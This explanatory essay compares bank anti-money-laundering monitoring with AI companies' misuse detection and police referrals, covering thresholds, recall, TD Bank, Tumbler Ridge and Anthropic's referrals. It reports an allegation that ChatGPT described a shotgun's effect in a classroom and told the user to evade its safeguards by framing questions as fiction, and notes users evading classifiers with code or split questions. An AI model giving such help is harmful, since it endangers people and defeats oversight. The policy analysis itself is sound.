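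Precision is low because harmful conversations are rare. The base rate, or the share of all activity that is misconduct, matters as much as the quality of the classifier. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) tested methods for detecting money laundering on five datasets, three of them simulated. Between 0.03% and 0.95% of the transactions in these datasets were labelled suspicious or illicit, and in a real network of transfers between banks the figure was 0.31%. If 0.31% of conversations were harmful, the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 74%, with no change to the software. A company may therefore be able to advertise high precision because the misconduct it looks for is common.

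A company can change its classifier's threshold, the score at which a conversation triggers an alert. The table shows results for three thresholds, using invented but plausible error rates and keeping coverage at 80%.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 48 | 800 | 5.7% |
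| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 72 | 8,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 97.5% | 1% | 78 | 80,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 24 more harmful conversations and adds 7,200 false alerts, or 300 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only 6 more and adds 12,000 false alerts for each one. That ratio would be absurd for detecting spam, but a company might accept it to detect requests for help with a biological weapon.

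Even at the low threshold, the company misses 22 harmful conversations, 20 of which are outside its coverage. If it instead kept the middle threshold and raised coverage to 100%, it would catch 18 more harmful conversations and add about 2,000 false alerts, or 111 for each extra catch. In this example, extending coverage adds far fewer false alerts per extra catch than lowering the threshold. The advantage might be smaller in practice if the uncovered conversations belong to customers who have paid for privacy.

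A company can reduce the number of false alerts that people have to read by first sending all 8,072 alerts to a second, slower classifier. If that classifier recognises 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly passes on 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive about 68 harmful conversations and 160 false alerts, and precision rises to 30%. But it may do worse than this, because the harmless conversations it receives are the ones that most resemble harmful ones. It also cannot recover harmful conversations that the first classifier missed.

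Judging accounts rather than single events also helps, because it raises the base rate. In the interbank data, 0.31% of transactions carried the label, but 2.13% of accounts had taken part in at least one of them. Lim and colleagues point out that the usual way of scoring accounts, averaging an account's transactions before looking for anything suspicious, can hide a few bad transfers among hundreds of ordinary ones. Their method examines each transaction separately and builds the account's score from the strongest signals. In all five datasets, it ranked accounts more accurately than the other methods trained on account labels. An AI company that averaged a user's scores over a year of conversations about recipes and homework could similarly miss a single conversation about nerve agents.

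### Why misses are hard to count

Reviewers can easily measure precision by reading the alerts and counting how many were right. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires knowing how much misconduct the system did not flag.

The obvious method is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Let the miss rate, *p*, be the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. The chance that a sample of *n* contains no harmful conversation is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*np*), which is 5% when *np* is about 3. So if reviewers read *n* conversations and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

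This is a weak guarantee when misconduct is rare. Suppose the company in the example reads 100,000 unflagged conversations and finds nothing. The miss rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 missed conversations a day. Since the system catches 72 a day, the result is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 19% to 100%. The true number of misses is 28 a day, so a sample of 100,000 would contain none of them about three times in four.

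To bound the miss rate at one in a million, reviewers would have to read about 3 million conversations and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 50 people. In the example, the true rate is 2.8 in a million, so they would find about eight. From those, they could roughly estimate the miss rate and learn what kind of conversation gets past the classifier.

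All of this assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. A language model could read 3 million conversations far more cheaply than people could, but it might miss the same harms as the classifier, especially if the same company trained both. The sample also has to be drawn from all conversations. If the company samples only conversations that its classifier examined, it can find the 8 harmful ones the classifier missed each day, but not the 20 the classifier never examined. The company also cannot sample conversations that nobody stored.

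Operators often learn from outsiders what their monitoring missed. According to the Department of Justice, one network of shell companies held accounts at TD Bank for more than 13 months and moved nearly $120 million before the bank filed a suspicious activity report, which it did only after law enforcement raised the matter. Such cases show that a system missed something, but they don't show what share of misconduct it catches, because law enforcement finds only some of what the bank misses. An operator can measure that share by planting known or imitated examples of misconduct, though only for the kinds of misconduct that the testers thought to imitate.

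### Testing just above and below the threshold

Banks can look for misses more cheaply by searching where they are most likely to be. Suppose a scenario raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash within five days. The bank's investigators review a sample of customers who deposited between $8,000 and $10,000, as if the system had raised alerts on them. If many deserve a suspicious activity report, the threshold is too high. The bank can also look at alerts just above the threshold, between $10,000 and $12,000. If almost none of them lead to a report, it can raise the threshold and save its investigators' time.

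The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* calls this above-the-line and below-the-line testing, and suggests that institutions with many transactions consider it. The Hong Kong banking supervisor's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (HKMA, 2024) reports that setting and tuning thresholds are among the usual steps in running a monitoring system. US agencies have also described periodic testing of thresholds as part of sound management, in a statement that may not have the force of law, according to Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*. The area just below a threshold also deserves attention because offenders who know the rule will try to stay just under it, like the restaurant that deposits $9,500 at a time.

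U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, ran such tests from 2007 to 2012, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the below-threshold transactions they had reviewed over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

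The bank's thresholds were so high because they depended on the number of staff. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) explains that one of its monitoring tools gave each account a risk score and raised a fixed number of alerts a month, starting from the highest scores. Under such a cap, the share of misconduct caught falls whenever misconduct increases, because the number of alerts stays the same. The bank also blocked some of its rules from raising a new alert on any account that had already raised one in the past 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. It employed about 30 investigators when it had more than $340 billion in assets.

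The bank later carried out a lookback, re-examining past activity to find what its monitoring had missed. The lookback covered only part of the period but led to more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppressed alerts. These findings confirmed the problem that the tests had indicated years earlier.

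TD Bank's managers knew about this kind of failure. In February 2018 another US bank, evidently U.S. Bank, settled with prosecutors. A TD executive then assured an internal committee that TD tested below the threshold of every scenario to see whether it should have filed reports. But TD had effectively stopped such testing by the beginning of that year. From 2018 to 2022 it tested one of its roughly 40 US scenarios, according to the Department of Justice. For scenarios that covered high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would have no effect or would reduce false positives. Tuning thresholds this way can save a bank money while steadily lowering recall.

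An AI company could run the same test on its classifier's scores. Suppose 5 of the 8 harmful conversations the classifier misses each day score just below the threshold, in a band of 20,000 conversations. Reviewers would find one harmful conversation for every 4,000 they read in that band, compared with one in about 360,000 among all unflagged conversations. The other three might score as low as ordinary chats, perhaps because the users wrote in code or split their project into innocent-looking questions. Reviewers could find those only through the large random sample or by using a signal other than the score, such as a group of new accounts asking related questions.

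## Response: what happens after an alert

After software raises an alert, someone has to work out what it means and decide what to do. Misconduct that the software detected can still go unchecked if nobody reads the alert in time, or if the operator reads it and tells no one.

### From alert to report at a bank

The alert about the restaurant that deposits $9,500 in cash every other day goes first to a junior analyst, who has a few minutes to look for an innocent explanation. This step is called triage, and most alerts end there. If the analyst finds no explanation, an investigator opens a case, reviews months of transactions, looks for linked accounts and may have the branch ask the owner where the cash comes from. A more senior employee or a committee then decides whether to report the activity.

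The legal bar for reporting is low. Under Treasury rules, a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, and up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. For urgent matters, such as terrorist financing, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

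US supervisors count the 30 days for filing from when the bank has reviewed the activity and knows or has reason to suspect that it is reportable, not from the alert. They expect the review to be prompt but set no number of days for it, so an alert can wait unread for months before the 30 days start. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking supervisors added that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, which saves investigators time but leaves outsiders with less to check.

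The bank does not have to close the account after filing a report. Many banks close accounts after repeated reports, but investigators sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep one open so they can trace the money. The bank may refuse. If it keeps the account and the deposits continue, it can file another report, for which FinCEN's timetable allows 120 days from the previous one.

### When alerts pile up

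In January 2023 New York's Department of Financial Services fined Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, $50 million and required it to spend another $50 million on compliance. Coinbase's New York licence carries duties against money laundering similar to a bank's. Its business grew very quickly in 2020 and 2021, and its compliance staff did not keep up. By late 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. It hired contractors to clear them, but the regulator found much of their work poor. Coinbase filed some suspicious activity reports months after learning of the activity.

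A small shortfall in review capacity can create a large backlog. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts can review 900. After a year, 36,500 alerts are waiting, and if the analysts take them in order, a new one waits about 40 days. The bank's coverage and recall haven't changed, but a fraudster can empty an account in an afternoon, well before an analyst reviews the alert.

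The bank can hire more analysts, which is slow and expensive. It can raise its alert thresholds, which lowers recall, or it can tell analysts to close alerts faster, in which case the analysts miss cases that the software flagged. A regulator who looks only at the size of the queue cannot tell whether a bank has hired enough analysts or is rushing the ones it has.

### How exchanges and platforms respond

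At a futures exchange, an analyst replays the orders behind the alert and asks the trader's broker who controls the account. If the explanation is unconvincing, staff investigate and can then close the matter, send a warning letter or bring charges. CFTC regulations permit only one warning letter per person for the same violation in any 12 months, so an exchange cannot keep warning a profitable customer indefinitely. A trader who contests the charges gets a hearing before a disciplinary panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the trader.

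A platform usually acts before it hears from the user. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons, handle complaints about the decision and let the user take the dispute to an outside body. The Act also requires hosting services to inform the police promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to take place.

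| | US bank | US futures exchange | Platform in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | 30 days from detecting grounds for a report, 60 without a suspect | Normally 12 months to finish an investigation | Timely action; one hour after an official order to remove terrorist content |
| Does the user find out? | No, the bank may not reveal the report | Yes, when the exchange brings charges | Yes, with reasons for a removal or suspension |
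| Can the user contest it? | Not the report | Yes, before a panel | Yes, inside the company and then outside it |
| When must the operator inform the state? | On suspicion of crime | When a disciplinary decision is final | On suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety |

Of the parties in the table, the bank's customer is in the weakest position, because they can't contest a report they don't know about. The usual defence is that a suspicious activity report does little by itself. It goes into a database, and an investigator may never open it.

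### Crying wolf

US law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports, but a bank that fails to report can face a large fine. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the effects of this imbalance in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011).

His model has two actors, a bank and a government. The bank pays to monitor transactions, judges how suspicious each one is without ever being certain, and decides which to report. The government has limited resources for investigation and uses the reports to choose its targets. If it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The fine depends on the outcome because nobody can prove afterwards how suspicious the transaction looked at the time. Reporting an innocent customer costs the bank only the paperwork.

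A simplified version makes the mechanism visible. Let *q* be the probability, in the bank's judgement, that a transaction is laundering. Let *c* be the cost of filing a report, *d* the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering, and *F* the fine. The bank saves money by reporting whenever the expected fine exceeds the cost of the report:

*q* × *d* × *F* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / (*dF*)

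Raising the fine therefore lowers the level of suspicion at which the bank reports. Suppose a report costs $500 and the government discovers 5% of unreported laundering. The bank has 1,000 transactions that it thinks are 30% likely to be laundering, 10,000 at 2% and 100,000 at 0.2%. The government can investigate 1,000 reports but cannot tell from the reports which transactions are most likely to be laundering.

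| Fine | Bank reports if suspicion exceeds | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases found in 1,000 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| $1 million | 1% | 11,000 | 500 | about 45 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 111,000 | 700 | about 6 |

With the highest fine, the government receives more than twice as many true cases as it does with the lowest fine, but it finds only about a fiftieth as many of them. In the extreme, a bank that reports every transaction tells the government nothing about which ones to investigate.

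Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. Lower fines alone are risky because fines also make banks pay for monitoring. A fee makes the bank more selective about what it reports without lowering the fine. In the example, a fee of $4,500 raises the cost of a report to $5,000, and with a $1 million fine the bank again reports only transactions above 10%. No large jurisdiction seems to have tried this, perhaps because charging a bank for reporting crime would be hard to defend in public after an attack.

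US banks filed about 62,000 reports in 1996, the first year of the current form, while FinCEN received about 4.6 million from all industries in the 2023 financial year. Takáts noted that money-laundering prosecutions fell in the years after the September 2001 attacks, while fines and reports rose. But reports also rose because there were more transactions and more industries were required to report, so the totals are weak evidence for his mechanism.

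The evidence on how much authorities use these reports is mixed. In 2017, 19 large US banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for such banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank that kept track, 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further. But criminal investigators at the US tax service reported that the main suspect appeared in a Bank Secrecy Act filing in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution in the 2022–2024 financial years.

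These numbers are compatible because a small share of reports can still involve most serious financial cases. The tax service's figure also includes routine cash reports, and it does not show that a filing started each case. The banks' figure understates use because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank.

Takáts's model assumes that extra reports make the useful ones harder to find. This assumption is the model's main weakness when applied to banks, because investigators can search the database. A weak report may take them almost no time until a second bank reports the same person, which makes the first report useful. His argument is stronger where somebody must act on each report at once, as police must when they hear that a person may be about to shoot people.

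### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), the dead included an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and 27 other people were wounded.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Its vice president of global policy described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which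 its system for detecting returning offenders had missed. It then reported that account to the police.

Detection worked for the first account. The software flagged a future killer among hundreds of millions of users and a person reviewed the case, which is more than many banks in this history did. The company then banned the account, which alerted the one person with a reason to evade the ban. A bank in the same position would have had to report its suspicion without telling the customer, and investigators could have asked it to leave the account open.

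According to Geist (2026), *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, OpenAI referred accounts to the police when it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new protocol.

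OpenAI has hardly changed the wording of its standard. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still commits the company to notifying police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The published threshold doesn't show that the company now asks for less evidence. Because of that change, it would now make the opposite decision about the same account.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably began before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. A lookback like U.S. Bank's might have led OpenAI to report the June account to the police in time, if it had changed its criteria early enough and still held the conversations.

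OpenAI's April account also describes its current review process. Automated tools flag a conversation or account. A trained reviewer reads it in context and dismisses it, acts on it or escalates it. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, consult experts on the difficult ones, and notify the police of those that meet the standard. Users can appeal against bans. The process resembles a bank's sequence of triage, investigation and decision, but OpenAI gives no deadline for any step and no count of the cases that reach each one.

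### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI has said that it considered calling the police but did not, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not calling in a letter to the town, VOCM reported. Who made the decision, what they knew and whether a call would have changed anything are in dispute.

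British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger and managers overruled them, so better-trained reviewers would not have helped. O'Leary's letter attributes the decision only to the company, so it does not settle whether managers overruled the reviewers.

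Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school had filed 30 suits earlier that month. They allege that OpenAI knew of a planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the evidence about policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation is there.

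The province also claims that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the effect of a call would have depended on what the police found and what they could lawfully do.

OpenAI refused the province's request for the conversations. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT made the danger worse while OpenAI was monitoring for it. Until the full record is public, outsiders cannot judge how close the June 2025 account came to the old threshold.

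### Canada's bill

Canada's federal government responded with Bill C-34, which was not yet law on 29 September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and set up crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence.

The bill relies mainly on disclosure to govern police referrals. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that operators would have to publish a digital safety plan describing any protocols they have for referring serious risks to law enforcement, with data on how often they use them. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, and the maximum penalty for breaking the law would be the greater of C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, according to GALA's *New digital safety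 regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

The disclosure rule would not itself require a company to refer anyone. A company with no protocol would have nothing to describe and could apparently still comply, although the Commission's guidance and the bill's broader duties would make that position uncomfortable. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but wanted more, and has since asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable under it. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others.

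Soon after the shooting, Geist argued for more transparency rather than more police reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, draws the opposite conclusion. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), he cites Tumbler Ridge as an example of what can go wrong when companies regulate themselves and don't have to report violent threats.

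### Anthropic's referrals to police

On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to local reporting cited in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Anthropic declined to show officers the messages, citing internal policy, according to The American Prospect.

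On 26 September a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Citing the arrest report, Constantin (2026) writes in *You are never truly anonymous* that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and a human review team passed them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home. She told them she used AI like a diary. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, she faces a felony charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

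In *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, Downing (2026) counted at least three such conversations that had reached police since August. In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described another, in which a user threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic gave the FBI his messages and personal data, and police in South Korea visited him and found no dangerous materials.

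Brinsa's complaint is that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but leave out who decides, how fast, against what threshold, and what happens to conversations that fall short of it. He does not think that Anthropic should have kept quiet about the August and September threats. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". A support page on government data requests makes an exception for emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". The privacy policy's wording is broad enough to cover a threat to break a window next year. Both documents only permit disclosure, so users and regulators cannot tell from them when Anthropic will call the police.

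In the San Francisco case, the delay from Friday to Tuesday was long if the company thought an armed man might be about to kill its staff. If it did not think so, it was applying a standard looser than imminence. The delay may have an innocent explanation, such as reviewers not seeing a flag until after the weekend, but that would be a small backlog of the kind that regulators fine banks for.

Publishing a threshold would help less than the criticism implies, since OpenAI published one and then changed its practice while barely changing the wording. It would be more informative to publish how many cases reviewers escalated, how many the company referred, how long each step took and what the police found. Worked examples of cases that did and did not meet the threshold would show how the company interprets it.

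### What a lower threshold gains and costs

The best argument for referring more cases is that the police know things the company does not. They can check whether a user owns firearms, has threatened a neighbour or has a court order against them. A conversation that leaves an AI company unsure may be decisive combined with those records, just as a weak bank report becomes useful when a second bank names the same customer. An AI company that waits until the conversation alone proves an imminent attack loses this advantage. It will also miss people who plan violence without telling a chatbot when and where.

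The burden of police referrals falls mostly on people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a strict threshold produces 100 referrals a year, 5 of them about people who would go on to attack someone. A looser threshold adds 1,000 referrals, 2 of them about future attackers. If the police prevent half of these attacks, the looser threshold prevents one more attack a year but leads to 998 more police inquiries into harmless people. Since Tumbler Ridge, many people would accept that trade, but an armed visit to someone in a mental-health crisis can itself end in a death, and a person can face prosecution over words they regarded as private.

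The tradeoff also gets worse as users adapt. Some people with violent thoughts tell a chatbot what they would not tell a person, which gives the company a chance to calm them down or direct them to help. If they expect a visit from the police, they may say nothing or move to a model on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for suicide when it said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, as TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reported.

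AI companies now have incentives much like those of Takáts's bank. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits for failing to make a referral, while Anthropic has had some bad press for making them. If courts award large damages for failing to report and nothing for needless referrals, a cautious company will refer anything that might look bad later, and police departments will have to work out which referrals matter. A statutory duty backed only by fines for failing to report would create the same incentive, and in the United States it would also raise constitutional questions. It would be strange to charge Takáts's reporting fee for a warning about a school shooting, but a regulator could get some of the same effect by examining samples of both referrals and cases the company closed, and criticising bad decisions of either kind.

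A company can also respond in ways that fall between doing nothing and calling the police. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and may notify the parents of signs of acute distress. In April it was preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Bill C-34 would require chatbots to direct users in crisis to intervention services. These responses harm an innocent user much less than a police visit does, so a company can reasonably use them on weaker evidence, but they are a poor response to someone who has decided on an attack and bought a gun.

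## Effectiveness: whether required monitoring reduces harm

A company that calls its monitoring effective may mean that it has a monitoring system, that the system works as designed, or that the system reduces harm. People often treat proof of one of these claims as proof of the next.

JPMorgan's surveillance system did not work as designed, because for years it received almost none of one exchange's orders. U.S. Bank's system did work as designed, but the design capped the number of alerts. Even a well-designed system that works may do little to reduce harm. Da Ying Sze settled on TD Bank after trying many others, so if TD had turned him away in his first month, he would probably have gone to the next most permissive bank. TD would have handled less dirty money, but the total across all banks might hardly have changed.

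An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a monitoring system exists, and outsiders can test whether it works. Showing that it reduces harm requires estimating how much misconduct there would have been without it, which is much harder when most misconduct is hidden.

### How countries are graded

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and organises inspections of one country by experts from others. Its early inspections mostly checked whether a country had the right laws and institutions, which FATF calls technical compliance. Since 2013 its inspectors have also rated effectiveness. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes effectiveness as the main component of an inspection and puts the burden of proof on the country.

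Inspectors rate a country's effectiveness on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether investigators use financial intelligence and whether criminals lose their proceeds. The ratings are high, substantial, moderate and low, and their definitions are loose. The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *FATF Guide* defines high as achieving the outcome "to a very large extent" with only minor improvements needed, and low as achieving it negligibly or not at all. FinIntegrity explains that inspectors reach these ratings by judging results, without working through a list of requirements.

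Countries do much better at passing the laws FATF recommends than at making them work. According to FATF figures reported by CoinGeek, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but the figure for effectiveness was 21%. A legislature can copy another country's statute in a few months, but training investigators and prosecutors takes much longer. In February, when it adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore, FATF (2026) said its current round of inspections puts more weight on results. Countries also now receive a list of recommended actions with deadlines, according to FATF (2026) in June.

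A good effectiveness rating is not evidence that laundering has fallen, because most of the outcomes describe what officials and banks do. A country with busy investigators and large confiscations could score well while crime grew. *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018) reviewed FATF's inspection reports and found little serious analysis of data in them. It concluded that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in any one country, so a reduction in laundering could not serve as the measure of success.

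### FinCEN's two-part test for banks

The United States has been trying to do the same for individual banks. Existing rules list what a bank's programme must contain but set no standard for its effectiveness, as FinCEN (2026) acknowledged in a summary of its April proposal. FinCEN's full proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), would define a programme as effective if the bank has established and maintained it.

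Establishing a programme means designing it properly. The bank must assess its own risks, write controls "reasonably designed" to address them, direct more attention to riskier customers, arrange independent testing, train staff, and put someone located in the United States in charge. It must also keep the design up to date. To maintain the programme, the bank must carry it out "in all material respects".

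TD Bank's history shows how the two parts would apply. When TD launched Zelle without monitoring it, the bank took on a new risk and left its controls unchanged. FinCEN would treat a failure to update controls for a significant new risk as a failure to establish a programme, even if the old programme was once adequate. A bank that designed good monitoring for Zelle and then let a data feed break would have failed to maintain its programme. FinCEN's examples of serious maintenance failures include monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions" and controls that lapse because the bank no longer has the resources to run them.

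By this definition, "effective" means well designed and working. A bank can pass without showing that laundering has fallen, or even that its reports have helped anybody. FinCEN reasons, sensibly, that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, so a programme should not fail because of a single miss. In a consultation before 2021, FinCEN asked whether an effective programme should also have to provide authorities with highly useful information. Under the 2026 proposal, usefulness is only one factor FinCEN's director would weigh when deciding whether to act against a bank.

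### What the proposal would change in enforcement

The change that matters most to banks would limit when regulators can punish them. Once a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN could bring an enforcement action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. The same limit would apply to formal supervisory demands for major corrections, including those that banking supervisors make under powers delegated by FinCEN. Isolated or technical lapses would not be enough for either. Regulators could still act against any failure to establish a programme, and criminal liability would not change.

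Banking supervisors would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action, unless an unsafe condition required them to move faster. They would have to consider FinCEN's view of whether the bank's programme was effective, but would not have to follow it.

Failures as large as TD's unmonitored payments and U.S. Bank's capped alerts would probably remain punishable. A bank that filed a handful of reports a week late, or documented a few reviews badly, would face much less risk of punishment. The cases in between are harder. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's software has stopped monitoring one small payment type. Today the examiner might demand a correction immediately. Under the proposal, the examiner could still raise the matter informally but could not formally demand a correction until the gap became significant, and by then money might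 have moved through it.

### Objections, and where the proposal stands

Some lawyers doubt that FinCEN's proposed rule would change much. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that many of the rule's core elements restate existing law and what supervisors already expect. K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* notes that FinCEN put many of its most important expectations about effectiveness in the preamble. The preamble carries less certain weight than the rule itself, so a bank and its examiner could disagree about whether those expectations are binding.

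FinCEN also anticipated the objection that banks might write "paper programs" that satisfy the text without catching anyone. It wrote that it does not intend to permit them, and that examiners would check whether a bank was spending its resources in line with its own risk assessment. But the bank writes that assessment, and FinCEN wants examiners to give banks considerable discretion on the grounds that they know their customers best. TD's managers also knew their business well, and used that knowledge to keep the budget flat. FinCEN considered a more prescriptive definition of effectiveness but rejected it, partly because it thought detailed requirements would produce more paper programs.

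Public comments on FinCEN's proposal closed on 9 June 2026. Three banking supervisors had issued a matching proposal in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July. All of these were still proposals on 26 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN plans to give banks 12 months after it issues a final rule, so the new test cannot apply before late 2027.

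### How much criminal money the authorities seize

Critics who argue that the anti-money-laundering regime as a whole fails usually point to the small share of criminal money that authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, estimated that crime generated about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze roughly 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol (2016), in *Does Crime Still Pay?*, found higher but still low rates in the European Union between 2010 and 2014. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?*, argued from figures like these that the policy has almost no effect on criminal finances.

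| Estimate | Area | Share of criminal money recovered |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime | World | Under 1% seized or frozen, probably about 0.2% |
| Europol | European Union | 2.2% frozen, 1.1% finally confiscated |
| Pol | World | About 0.1%, or $3 billion of $3 trillion a year |

By Pol's figures, businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times the $3 billion that authorities recover.

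In these fractions, the amount confiscated is much better known than the total criminal proceeds, because governments keep records of what they confiscate, though not always good ones. Total proceeds are a guess, and the UN office's range for 2009 was 2.3% to 5.5% of world output. The true recovery rate could be double or half the estimate without anyone knowing. But even if Pol's figure were ten times too low, authorities would be recovering only 1% of criminal money, so it is safe to conclude that they recover very little.

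The low recovery rate does not show that the policy is useless. Confiscation depends on police, prosecutors and courts as much as on banks. Even if a bank reported every launderer, the recovery rate would stay at zero if nobody investigated. The rate also leaves out crimes that people did not commit because they could not safely bank the money. If the controls deterred only 1% of $3 trillion in crime, that would be worth $30 billion a year, ten times what Pol thinks authorities recover. No estimate of criminal proceeds is precise enough to show a change of that size, so the seizure figures are consistent with either a useful deterrent or none.

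### Evidence for deterrence and investigative value

*Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2020) is an unusually good test of whether bank controls change criminals' behaviour. It compares Colombian towns with a lot of drug trafficking to other towns, before and after Colombia tightened its rules in 2008 to keep drug money out of the banks. Bank deposits fell in the trafficking towns after the change, which suggests that the rules drove some dirty money out of the banks. It does not show that drug trafficking decreased, since traffickers could have kept their money in cash or bought cattle.

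The rules also did unintended harm. Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas cut their lending elsewhere, including in towns with little or no trafficking. Small firms that borrowed from those banks invested less, sold less and employed fewer people.

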